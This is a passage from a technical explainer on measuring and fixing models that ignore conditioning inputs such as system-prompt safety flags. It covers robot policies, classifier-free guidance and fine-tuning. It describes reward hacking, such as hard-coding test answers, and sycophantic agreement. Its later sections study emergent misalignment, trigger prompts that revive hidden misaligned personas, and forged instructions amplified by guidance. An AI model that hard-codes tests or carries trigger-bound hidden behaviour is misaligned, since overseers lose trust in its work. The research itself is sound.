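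However, it can rule out strong reliance. If the assistant should refuse all of these requests under "strict" and none under "permissive", the refusal rates should differ by 100 points. A developer who had set the cut-off at 20 points could call this neglect, because the whole range lies below 20. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance and calls them equivalence bounds.

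To measure the effect more precisely, the developer can send the same 500 requests under both instructions. Requests that get the same outcome both times add almost no noise. If u requests are refused only under "strict" and v only under "permissive", the margin of error is 1.96 × √(u + v − (u − v)² / 500) / 500. The table shows three combinations of u and v that give the same refusal rates, 62% and 58%.

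| Refused only under "strict" | Refused only under "permissive" | Difference | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10 | 4 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 80 | 4 points | 5.2 points |
| 130 | 110 | 4 points | 6.1 points |

In the first row, the instruction has a small but real effect. In the last row, pairing the answers doesn't help, because the answers under the two instructions are as unrelated as answers to separate requests. Almost half the answers in that row changed, which the overall percentages don't show. The changes could come from the instruction or from random sampling. Running the strict instruction twice and counting how many answers differ would help separate the two.

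Using more requests also narrows the margin, but halving it takes four times as many. With separate samples, a test needs about 2,350 requests per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference. With paired requests that behave as in the first row, it needs about 385. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a calculator for this kind of planning.

These figures assume the requests are independent. If the 500 requests are 100 questions in five wordings each, and all five wordings of a question always get the same answer, the margin for separate samples grows from 6 points to almost 14. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions instead of single wordings.

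### Conflicts and the two routes of a command

Another test is to make c conflict with something else the model could rely on. Goyal and colleagues used passages that contradicted known facts. To test a safety flag, a developer can set it to one value and give the model requests that always appeared with the other value in training, such as the medicine questions at the school. The test should use instructions the model ought to obey, not false claims.

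A conflict can also reveal that one input has two opposing effects. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* moved the requested object away from the place the policy had learned to associate with the command. In π0.5, the command can reach the action by two routes. In the grounding route, information from the command passes through the parts of the network that process the image, then to the part that produces the action. In the direct route, it passes straight to the action part. The experimenters blocked one route at a time and counted how often the gripper first closed on the moved object.

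| Blocked route | Reaches in 200 trials |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29 |
| Grounding | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The command thus guided the arm to the object by the direct route and to the object's usual place by the other. A single score for reliance on the command would have mixed the two effects. The conflict was not visible when the object was in its usual place, because the policy still reached it in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

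Strengthening a neglected input as a whole can therefore backfire. Amplifying the effect of the entire command reduced reaches for a moved can of alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. Amplifying the grounding route and suppressing the direct one instead raised reaches for moved objects on LIBERO Object from 22.0% to 52.6%, without further training.

### Why attention weights don't settle the matter

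Inspecting attention weights cannot replace these tests, because a weight shows only how much one position in the network draws on another, not what information it takes or whether that information affects later layers.

In the same robot experiment, attention did not reliably predict behaviour. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image, yet the arm still mostly went to the old place. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of successful reaches, but the action part's attention to the object hardly changed.

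Low attention to c is also weak evidence of neglect, because information from c can travel through other positions, as it does in the grounding route. Attention maps are useful for choosing which connection to block, and the evidence then comes from how blocking it changes the output. This result needs the same caution as removing c, because blocking a connection also puts the network in an unfamiliar state.

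### Sweeps and probabilities

If c is a target score or a strictness level from 1 to 5, testing only the two extremes can miss that a model treats the values in between alike. For example, a model might refuse equally often at levels 1 to 4 and change only at level 5. The developer should therefore run the same requests at every level, including levels absent from training if people will use them, and plot the model's responses against the correct ones.

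Probabilities can reveal effects that the chosen answers hide. Suppose the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.99 under "strict" and 0.70 under "permissive". If it always outputs the likeliest answer, it refuses both times and a swap test finds no change. But with the two flags equally common, the flag provides 0.14 bits about a sampled answer:

H(0.845) − ½ [H(0.99) + H(0.70)] ≈ 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14

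Here H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability, and 0.845 is the average of the two probabilities. Averaged over requests, this is I(ŷ; c | x, θ) from the definition of neglect, so the developer can compare it with the number of bits c is worth in the task. Using the average over flags as the "without c" case also avoids an empty prompt. Next-token probabilities also remove some of the noise from sampling answers, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them.

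The result can still mislead, because an assistant that always picks the likeliest answer would refuse under both flags despite the 0.14 bits.

### A control trained on shuffled labels

The last test is to train a second model, as a control, on the same data with the values of c randomly reassigned. Each value appears as often as it did in the first model's training, but the control can't learn what it means. If swapping c affects both models equally, the first model's response to the swap doesn't show that it learned to use c.

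*Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (Xiao, 2026) applied this to computer-aided design. Xiao fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter code model on 10,000 programs that draw solid parts. Each program began with a header listing features such as "circle" or "thin". For the control, Xiao shuffled the headers so that every program received another program's header. At test time, the models completed 400 new programs from their first 40%. Software then ran the completed programs and measured the share of intended features in each finished solid, scoring programs that failed to run as zero.

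| Training | Header at test time | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct headers | Correct | 0.523 |
| Correct headers | From another program | 0.325 |
| Correct headers | None | 0.243 |
| No headers | None | 0.406 |
| Deranged headers | Correct | 0.343 |
| Deranged headers | From another program | 0.340 |

A wrong header worsened the first model's result by 0.198 and barely affected the control's, so the first model's response depended on the link it had learned between headers and programs. Its output also moved towards the wrong header's content. It produced an unintended polygon, thin shape or tall shape 31 to 35 percentage points more often when the header named that feature. Circles hardly changed, probably because the first 40% of a program had often fixed them already.

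When given a wrong header, the model also did worse than the one that had never trained with headers. The deficit was 0.058 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.089), counting each of the 298 distinct prompts from the 400 programs once. A model that has learned to use c can therefore do worse with a wrong c than if it had never learned to use it. Checking the header's format wouldn't prevent this, since the wrong header was valid for another part.

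"Worse than none" applies only to the comparison with a separately trained model. Removing the header from the first model lowered its score even further, to 0.243. A removal test would have shown a drop of 0.28, but the model scored only 0.117 higher than one trained without headers. Much of the drop came from removing an input the model had been trained with.

The control was weaker than the model trained without headers, whichever header it received, so the experiment can't establish why a wrong header pushes the first model below that baseline. The control's score could still have fallen, but it didn't. The results cover one small model and one kind of program, and even the original programs scored only 0.567, partly because many of them failed to run. A developer who uses this test should check that the control can still do the task, because a broken control would also show no response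 to c. The evaluator-label project makes the same kind of comparison with language models.

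## Choosing a remedy

The right remedy for neglect depends on its cause. If the training data let a model guess the conditioning input c, a new architecture may change little. If the model never learned what c means, no adjustment at inference time can supply the meaning. So it makes sense to examine the training data first, then the objective and the network, and then methods that leave the weights unchanged.

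### Pairing one request with several instructions

The most direct remedy for a redundant input is to train on contrasting pairs, which are examples with the same main input x but different values of c and different correct answers. For the assistant, a developer writes two answers to the request about the locked car, giving instructions under "permissive" and a refusal under "strict". If the two flags are equally common, the flag can't be predicted from the request, and a model that ignores it incurs a full bit of extra loss on each of these examples. The model can't avoid this loss by memorising one answer per request, because the correct answer depends on the flag.

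The request should be worded identically in both halves, since any difference could reveal the flag. One way to check this is to train a classifier to predict c from x.

A few contrasting examples can help a lot. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of one usual task per scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. The table shows totals over ten trials on each of four alternative tasks. Its last column shows the results when the guidance method described later in this section is added.

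| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes in 40 trials | With guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Forty trials leave a wide margin of error, but the trend is steep for so little extra data.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, avoided new demonstrations altogether by adding alternative endings to existing recordings. For a robot that drives around buildings and campuses, the method works as follows:

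1. A program cuts each recorded drive into short pieces, such as "turn left" or "go forward", according to how sharply the robot turned.
2. At the boundary between two pieces, a vision-language model proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed there, and the matching short command. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the alternative might be to turn left towards a door.
3. A small policy that knows only the short commands generates the movements, which become a new ending for the recording.

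The small policy has little reason to neglect its commands, because the program derives them from the movements themselves.

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound. Write s for the short command that describes the robot's action y:

I(y; c | x) ≥ H(s | x) − H(s | c, x)

If four short commands are equally common at a junction and each full instruction fits only one of them, the right-hand side is two bits. If only one action is recorded at that junction, the right-hand side is zero.

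In tests with 27 instructions in three environments, training with the extra endings doubled the success rate compared with training on the original data. The method requires many calls to a large model, whose proposals may be wrong. The new endings are also short, and the robot never sees where they would have led.

### When there is no second answer

Contrasting pairs need a second correct answer, which doesn't always exist. A noisy picture has one noise level, so a developer can't pair it with a second level. A true document about a country's capital also supports only one answer. The developer could alter the document, but Goyal and colleagues found that training on altered passages can lower accuracy on factual passages.

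In other cases a second answer exists but nobody knows it. A medical record shows what a doctor prescribed under the guidelines of the time, but not what the doctor would have prescribed for the same patient under different guidelines. In some scenes, a robot has only one sensible task.

A pair can also be possible but undesirable. No flag should unlock help with a bomb, so the permissive half of a pair about bombs would be a harmful training example.

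If the answers in some training examples depend on the conditioning input c, a developer can give those examples more influence. Goyal and colleagues' filter removes examples whose answers are predictable without c, and Wang and colleagues' indicator tokens mark those whose answers depend on it. Yin and colleagues' selective penalty discourages memorisation. None of these methods helps if c is redundant in every example.

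### Rewarding outputs that reveal the input

Changing the objective is another option when new data would be too expensive. In LangForce, Lian and colleagues reward a robot's policy for actions that make the command easier to guess. The reward is a log-likelihood ratio:

log p(c | y, x) − log p(c | x) = log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. If the command is to open a drawer and the robot reaches for a bottle instead, the action makes the true command harder to guess, so the reward is negative.

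To estimate these quantities, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens to the input of a vision-language model and pass only the model's internal states at those tokens to the part that produces actions. Each token's state can depend only on what comes before it. In one training pass, the learned tokens come after the image but before the command, so their states can't depend on the command. In the other, they come after both. The loss combines imitation losses from both passes with the reward, and the model uses only the second ordering at test time. Lian and colleagues also prevent training from changing the estimate of p(c | x), because the model could otherwise increase the ratio by getting worse at language.

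| Test | Success with ordinary training | Success with LangForce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimplerEnv, four simulated tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Real arm, four kinds of vegetable | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Real arm, block of an unseen colour | 6.7% | 30.0% |

The learned tokens alone raised the SimplerEnv score to only 57.5%, so most of the gain on SimplerEnv came from the second pass and the reward. Training needs two passes, but they share the image processing, and Lian and colleagues call the extra training time marginal. Inference takes no longer.

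Averaged over the data, LangForce's ratio equals I(y; c | x), which can't exceed H(c | x), the uncertainty about the command given the image. If every image reveals its command, this bound is zero and the method has nothing to reward. LangForce can make better use of the ambiguity in the data but can't create any, and Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution.

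It is also unclear why LangForce works. The learned tokens that stand in for the action in the reward are computed from the image alone, so they can't carry any information about the command that isn't in the image. The results support the training recipe as a whole more than the derivation behind it. Part of the benefit may come from preserving the model's language ability, since the LangForce policy could still hold a coherent conversation and the ordinarily trained policy could not.

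Using this reward on a language model would need care, because an output can reveal c without obeying it. For example, an assistant that began every answer with "strict" or "permissive" would make the flag easy to guess, even if the rest of the answer never changed. The objective therefore has to keep the ordinary loss on correct answers.

### Setting a minimum for a latent code

Latent codes need a different change to the objective, because a variational autoencoder's loss penalises the information in its code. The free-bits method exempts a fixed amount of information, λ, by replacing the penalty D, the code's divergence from the prior, with max(λ, D). Once D has fallen to λ, removing more information from the code no longer lowers the loss.

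A delta-VAE instead restricts the encoder so that its distribution can never match the prior. Suppose the prior for each number in the code is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder's curve must have a standard deviation of 0.5. The divergence is then at least 0.46 bits per number, wherever the encoder's curve is centred. Because the model can't avoid this penalty by leaving the code empty, it is more likely to learn to put useful information there.

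Both methods enforce a minimum divergence throughout training, whereas KL annealing removes the penalty only temporarily and word dropout weakens the decoder. But the developer has to choose the minimum, and too high a value makes the code carry information the model doesn't need. A minimum divergence also doesn't guarantee that the decoder uses the code. Neither method has a direct equivalent for a system prompt, because a system prompt has no KL penalty.

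### Where and when the input enters the network

A network can also lose the signal from c if it receives c in only one place. In image generation, c may be a map of the shapes the picture should contain. The simplest design attaches this map to the noisy image at the network's input. *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning* (Abdulkadir, 2026) explains that the signal can then weaken as it passes through the layers. ControlNet, a widely used addition to image generators, instead feeds the map into the network at several resolutions. The connecting layers start with all their weights at zero, so at first they don't change the pretrained network's output.

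Abdulkadir's model used the design that needs less compute and had weak control over what it drew, but without a matched comparison this only suggests that the design was the cause. The remedy is also less useful for language models, which can already attend to the system prompt in every layer.

The order of training may matter more for robots. Many policies connect a pretrained vision-language model to a randomly initialised network that produces the actions. Xu and colleagues argue that this action network quickly learns to act from the image alone and sends back gradients that damage the pretrained model's ability to understand language. Their method, APT, first trains the action network on images and actions without commands, while the vision-language model stays frozen. It then adds new layers, brings in the commands through adjustable gates and trains everything together.

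To keep the policy from neglecting commands, the first stage trains the action network without them. This stage is meant to teach the network how to move, so that it can learn what commands add once they are introduced. The table compares the same design with and without this stage on a pick-and-place test that requires the policy to use its command.

| Test setting | Success without the first stage | Success with it |
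| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar objects | 88% | 98% |
| New objects | 56% | 84% |
| New containers | 66% | 92% |
| New objects and surroundings | 34% | 58% |

APT's main drawback is that it needs an extra stage of pretraining on a large collection of robot data. It still helped when Xu and colleagues used only the data for the task at hand, but it helped much less with new objects.

### Amplifying the input at inference time

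Classifier-free guidance strengthens c without changing the model's weights. It runs the model twice at each step, once with c and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + γ [log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)]

The scores are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The model ignores c if γ is 0 and behaves normally if γ is 1, while larger values amplify the effect of c. The expression in brackets is the ratio that LangForce rewards during training.

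Context-aware decoding, which *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced for documents, uses the same formula with γ written as 1 + α. For passages that contradict what a model has learned, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used the recommended α of 0.9 (γ = 1.9). The two runs double the computation, according to the same paper.

Suppose a strict instruction raises the assistant's probability of refusing a request from 50% to 55%. This multiplies the odds of refusal, which start at 1, by about 1.22. Guidance with a γ of 5 raises that factor to the fifth power, which gives odds of about 2.73, or a 73% probability of refusal. The table shows three other cases.

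| Refusal without the instruction | Refusal with it | Refusal with γ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 5% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | 27% |

In the second row the instruction has a similar effect on the odds, but refusal starts out so unlikely that it remains rare. In the third row the model ignores the instruction completely, so the difference is zero and guidance changes nothing. In the last row the model responds in the wrong direction, and guidance makes that worse. A developer should therefore run a swap test before turning guidance on. (The example treats refusal as a single choice, whereas a real model applies the formula to every token.)

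Results with robots fit the third row. Fang and colleagues applied the formula to predicted movements instead of log-probabilities. Across their tests with new commands, guidance raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly responded to the commands, went from 0.4% to 0.9%, even with a γ of 3.0 instead of 1.5.

Running the model without c is a problem if it has never trained that way. Developers of image generators usually deal with this by removing c from a random share of the training examples. When Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, the share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object fell from 39.3% to 9.5% on one group of tasks, even with guidance. They suggest that the missing commands weakened the policy's use of language. APT also trains without commands, but does so before the action network has learned to use any.

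A separate network trained only on images gave better results, raising the success rate of π0.5 to 21.7% and that of OpenVLA-OFT to 2.1%. Training it took about three hours on eight H100 processors. Running it nearly doubled the memory needed and increased the time to plan each short sequence of movements from 80 to about 133 milliseconds.

### Guidance for system prompts

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to general text generation, amplifying the whole prompt on standard benchmarks. With a γ of 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. But its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. Too much guidance also hurt a small programming model, which solved 11.0% of problems on the first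 attempt without guidance, 11.8% with a γ of 1.1 and only 8.6% with a γ of 2.

Sanchez and colleagues also amplified only the system prompt of a chat assistant. In a blind comparison, people preferred the guided answers 75% of the time at the best setting, a γ of 3. The models they tested are old, and newer ones follow system prompts much better without amplification.

*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) combines guidance with a learned score to rerank the model's ten most likely tokens at each step. The method compares the model's predictions under the real system prompt with those under a neutral placeholder, and its default setting corresponds to a γ of 3. The placeholder avoids some of the disruption that a missing prompt can cause. A small added network also scores how well each token fits the system prompt. Kim and colleagues trained it on about 65,000 pairs of answers, where one answer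 in each pair followed the system prompt better than the other.

The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average grade | Time per token relative to normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Asterisks around the system prompt | 3.56 | 1.00 |
| Learned score only | 3.43 | 1.04 |
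| Guidance only | 3.68 | 2.02 |
| Both | 3.95 | 2.18 |

Adding the asterisks takes no extra computation, but it lowered the same model's scores on two other instruction-following benchmarks. The learned score takes little extra computation and may be useful where guidance fails, because it can favour the right token even if the system prompt makes no difference to the model's own predictions.

Kim and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user contradicted the system prompt. In multi-turn conversations, the share of fully correct answers rose from 6.5% to 25.0%, a large improvement, but three quarters were still not fully correct. The gains were smaller for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average grade rose from 3.91 to 4.32. Raising the weight on guidance from 2 to 3 slightly lowered the Qwen model's grade.

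*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that guidance and realistic training data both improve compliance, but neither makes it reliable. In its stress test, chat and reasoning models followed a few if-then rules fairly well, but their success fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20. Guidance amplifies the whole system prompt, so it may not make a model follow a single rule it has overlooked.

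Guidance can improve images for reasons other than making a model follow its prompt, so its popularity in image generation isn't evidence that image models tend to ignore their prompts. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that build a picture piece by piece. When these models always chose the most likely next piece, they tended to repeat the previous one and produced images of almost plain colour. Guidance corrected this because it uses the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and the repetition appears in both, so it largely cancels out. Guidance runs the model twice, and reusing part of the first run's computation in the second reduced the attention computation by about 25% with little loss of quality.

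### The harm from relying on the input too much

A model that relies strongly on c will also follow c when c is wrong. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model when the United States normalised relations with China. It correctly answered January 1, 1979 without a passage, but answered 1978 when given a passage that mentioned a major announcement in that year. Three versions of context-aware decoding gave the same wrong answer. On 100 questions with misleading passages like this one, Llama-3.1-8B was right 50% of the time without the passage and 29% with it.

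Their remedy is a gate that decides for each token whether to use the passage. If the passage barely changes the prediction and the model is confident without it, the gate uses the prediction without the passage. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the passage, amplifying the passage's influence if that prediction is uncertain. Only 1 to 2% of tokens needed amplification. In controlled tests with three models, adding the gate to existing amplifiers raised accuracy by 7 to 42 points. However, the gain over simply giving the model the passage was only two points on the 100 misleading questions, from 29% to 31%.

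A gate like this suits facts better than safety instructions. If a strict instruction lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 80% to 75%, the gate will discard the instruction because the change is small and the model is confident. Guidance is meant to strengthen such weak responses to an instruction.

Forged instructions are more dangerous than misleading passages. Mu and colleagues point out that attackers can take control of an application by exploiting a model's strong tendency to follow instructions. Guidance makes this worse if it amplifies the forged text. The last row of the refusal table could describe a forged permissive flag, which lowers refusal by only 5 points without guidance but by 23 points with it. The developer should therefore amplify only text from a trusted source and include everything else, such as user messages and retrieved documents, in both runs, so that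 the difference between the runs reflects only the trusted text.

Even a genuine system prompt can contain bad instructions. Kim and colleagues warn that their method could make models follow hidden or undesirable instructions more consistently, without the user's knowledge.

Robots can also come to rely on language at the expense of vision. Xu and colleagues showed the difference by modifying LIBERO in two ways, moving objects and changing the command. The figures are averages over the four task groups.

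| Policy | Success after moving objects | Success after changing the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, with the whole model trained | 27% | 28% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce depends so much on the command that it underuses the image. The policies also differ in design and training data, so this explanation is uncertain. Still, a developer who tests only the response to new commands would miss the drop in the first column.

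### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table gives a first remedy for each cause. When the cause is a reward for breaking the instruction, the first remedy is to change the reward. If that isn't possible, the developer can try recontextualization, which trains the model on its answers under a different instruction from the one that produced them.

| Diagnosed cause | First remedy |
| --- | --- |
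| The model can guess c from x | Add contrasting pairs |
| Pairs are impossible, but some examples are informative | Filter out the redundant examples, or reward outputs that reveal c |
| c never varied in training | Add examples with other values of c |
| The loss penalises information in a latent code | Use free bits or a delta-VAE |
| The reward favours breaking the instruction | Correct the reward |
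| c enters an image generator only at its input and fades | Feed c into several layers |
| A new action network learns to act from images alone | Pretrain it before adding commands |
| The model responds to c correctly but weakly | Use guidance, with a γ chosen on separate test requests |
| The model follows a wrong or forged c | Check where c comes from before strengthening anything |

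## Keeping safety instructions effective in supervised fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a language model with the same system prompt in front of every example. Because the prompt never varies, I(y; c | x) is zero within the training set, but this doesn't imply that the model will learn to ignore the prompt.

### What a constant prompt leaves open

If a developer fine-tunes the assistant on thousands of examples that all carry the permissive flag and contain detailed, helpful answers, two very different models would fit these examples equally well.

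| What the model has learned | Under "permissive" | Under "strict" | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer in detail | Detailed answer | Detailed answer | Same |
| Answer in detail if the flag is "permissive" | Detailed answer | Refusal, as before | Same |

If the new behaviour has become general, the strict flag no longer works, which is a case of neglect. If the behaviour is tied to the permissive flag, the strict flag works as before and the model relies heavily on c. The learning rate and the length of training can affect which of these happens. Many real models end up in between, showing the behaviour strongly under the training prompt, less under similar prompts and rarely elsewhere.

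The better outcome depends on the behaviour. A developer who teaches a model maths wants the skill to work under every prompt, but a developer whose data contain unwanted behaviour would prefer to confine it to a prompt that users never see.

### Behaviour that spreads to other prompts

In a series of experiments, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, behaviour trained under one flag value spread to another. Each prompt gave a rule, such as to mention elephants if the flag was 0 and cats otherwise, followed by the flag and an everyday question, such as how to make a cake. The model followed the rule before fine-tuning. The experimenters then trained it on answers that another model had written for prompts with flag 0, all of which mentioned elephants, as the rule required. After training at a high learning rate, the model also mentioned elephants when the flag was 1. The model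 failed in the same way when the flag chose between Spanish and English.

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. With a rate N times lower, where N was between 6 and 30, the flag kept working for far more than N times as many steps. In cases where the high rate broke the flag in S steps, the lower rate had not broken it after 6NS steps, and in some settings not even after 50NS. So if 100 steps at the high rate break the flag, it may still work after 6,000 steps at a tenth of that rate.

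The high rates also lowered scores on maths and instruction-following tests in many settings. Training on about 40 more examples often restored most of the lost performance, so the high rates had probably suppressed these skills rather than erasing them.

This spread interested the experimenters because it could remove a bad behaviour that a model shows only in situations absent from training. But it is a failure for an operator who relies on the flag, so a developer should test flag values that are missing from the fine-tuning data, and repeat the test after raising the learning rate.

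### Behaviour that stays with the training prompt

Inoculation prompting relies on the model not learning to ignore its instructions. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour found in the training data, then removes it at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the model learned both habits and showed them even on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish" and that prompt was removed at test time, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

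In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. After training with the inoculation prompt on only the Spanish half, it reliably answered in French. Here the prompt did vary within the training set, so the data themselves linked it to Spanish.

The method also works on a more worrying problem called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing code with hidden security holes, can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues sharply reduced this broader misbehaviour on three datasets by adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. Without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow fault that the data directly taught.

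The likely explanation is that the prompt changes where training starts. Suppose the model gives a bad answer a probability of 1% without the inoculation prompt and 90% with it. The loss on that answer is 6.6 bits without the prompt and 0.15 bits with it, and the push to make the answer more likely falls from 0.99 to 0.10. With the prompt, the model has little left to learn, so its behaviour under other prompts changes less. This is consistent with I(y; c | x) being zero, because that quantity compares values of c within one training set, while the two losses here come from separate training runs.

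Tan and colleagues tested this idea by first teaching a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. So a prompt can inoculate through associations the model has learned, even if it doesn't describe the behaviour.

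Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested four kinds of bad training data:

- programs that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its answer
- restaurant ratings that depend on whether a review mentions the ambiance
- maths replies that always agree with the user
- persuasive but toxic forum posts

Inoculation reduced the bad behaviour in all four cases without much loss of the skill the data were meant to teach. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually inoculated better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The hard-coding test was an exception. None of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model hard-code anything before fine-tuning, but they still worked as inoculation prompts, so how much a prompt draws out the behaviour before training can't fully explain how well it inoculates.

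The method is sensitive to wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Simple prompts can also fail when the bad behaviour is hard to describe. On more realistic cheats in programming and writing tasks, a general request to cheat made little difference, and the prompt that worked was close to the one used to generate the data.

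Longer training may also weaken the effect. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in two settings and suggest that the model gradually loses its original understanding of the prompt. This would fit the flag experiments, where training at a high rate on prompts that said "Reward hack" also led a model to cheat when the prompt said "Don't reward hack".

### How much any fixed prompt would do

Part of the benefit of inoculation may not depend on the prompt's content. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* repeated seven experiments from these two papers using irrelevant training prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". In five of them, training with an irrelevant prompt also suppressed some of the learned behaviour when the prompt was removed at test time. It had no such effect in the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, and the replication of the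 hard-coding experiment was inconclusive.

A fixed inoculation prompt can also suppress behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Replacing it with thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted behaviour, but in most cases it restored the unwanted behaviour as well.

The original papers included controls of this kind, with different results. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt that described a model writing code for users but didn't mention the errors in the code, and it didn't reduce emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as not to write C#, did much worse than real inoculation prompts. The replications used smaller models and one training run per condition, so single results could be noise. The meaning of the prompt seems to matter most when inoculation works well, but the share of the effect that any fixed prompt would achieve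 varies a lot between experiments. A developer can measure this share by training a control model with an irrelevant prompt.

A prompt that asks for exactly the behaviour in the training data can also be misleading. If the model already produces the training answers when given that prompt, it has almost nothing to learn, good or bad, so a low rate of bad behaviour after training shows only that the model changed little.

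### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Behaviour that appears only with its training prompt is still in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) looked for such behaviour by making test questions resemble the training data. It studied three common remedies: inoculation, mixing in harmless examples, and fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary test | Misaligned answers, test resembling the training data |
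| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that the user requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The only change in the first three rows was a system prompt that told the model to put its answer inside a Python string. In the last row, the question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect with the teaching data (0.3%), so the result doesn't hold for every model.

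Some of the prompts that brought the behaviour back in inoculated models were harmless or even opposite in meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The test questions included the same unusual formatting request as those 90 examples. Models trained on these data without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time without a system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100%.

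The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although it forbids the behaviour. Results varied widely between copies of the model. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only prompts that closely matched it triggered the persona.

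In this failure, the model responds to the form of the prompt but gets its meaning wrong. This differs from neglect because the output still depends strongly on c. A developer who adds a rule against some behaviour should therefore check that the rule doesn't resemble a prompt from training. Testing the model without a system prompt would not reveal the problem.

Training on a model's own answers helped in one experiment. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while teaching it to give false answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time if another model had written the false answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With self-written answers, harmless or opposite prompts also no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not Qwen3-32B.

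In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) say that Anthropic has used inoculation in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6. Because any user can type an English inoculation prompt, they propose using a new token that has no typed form. They first train the token to stand for the bad behaviour, then fine-tune with it as the whole system prompt, and delete it before release. Half the training examples are clean answers under neutral, unrelated or negated prompts, so the conditioning input c varies and the data link the bad behaviour to the token.

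The table shows results for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programs that hard-code test answers. Before fine-tuning, it hard-coded answers 31.5% of the time when asked to.

| Inoculation label | Hard-coding, ordinary prompts | Hard-coding when a user types the English label or something close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| English sentence, with clean examples | 4.3% | 72.9% |
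| New token, with clean examples | 4.4% | 29.7% |

Both labels kept the behaviour out of ordinary use. With the new token, typing the English request had about the same effect as before fine-tuning. But the method failed on flattery and harassment. It also hides the behaviour without deleting it, so an attacker with access to the weights could recover much of it on two of the three models that Africa and Holmes tested.

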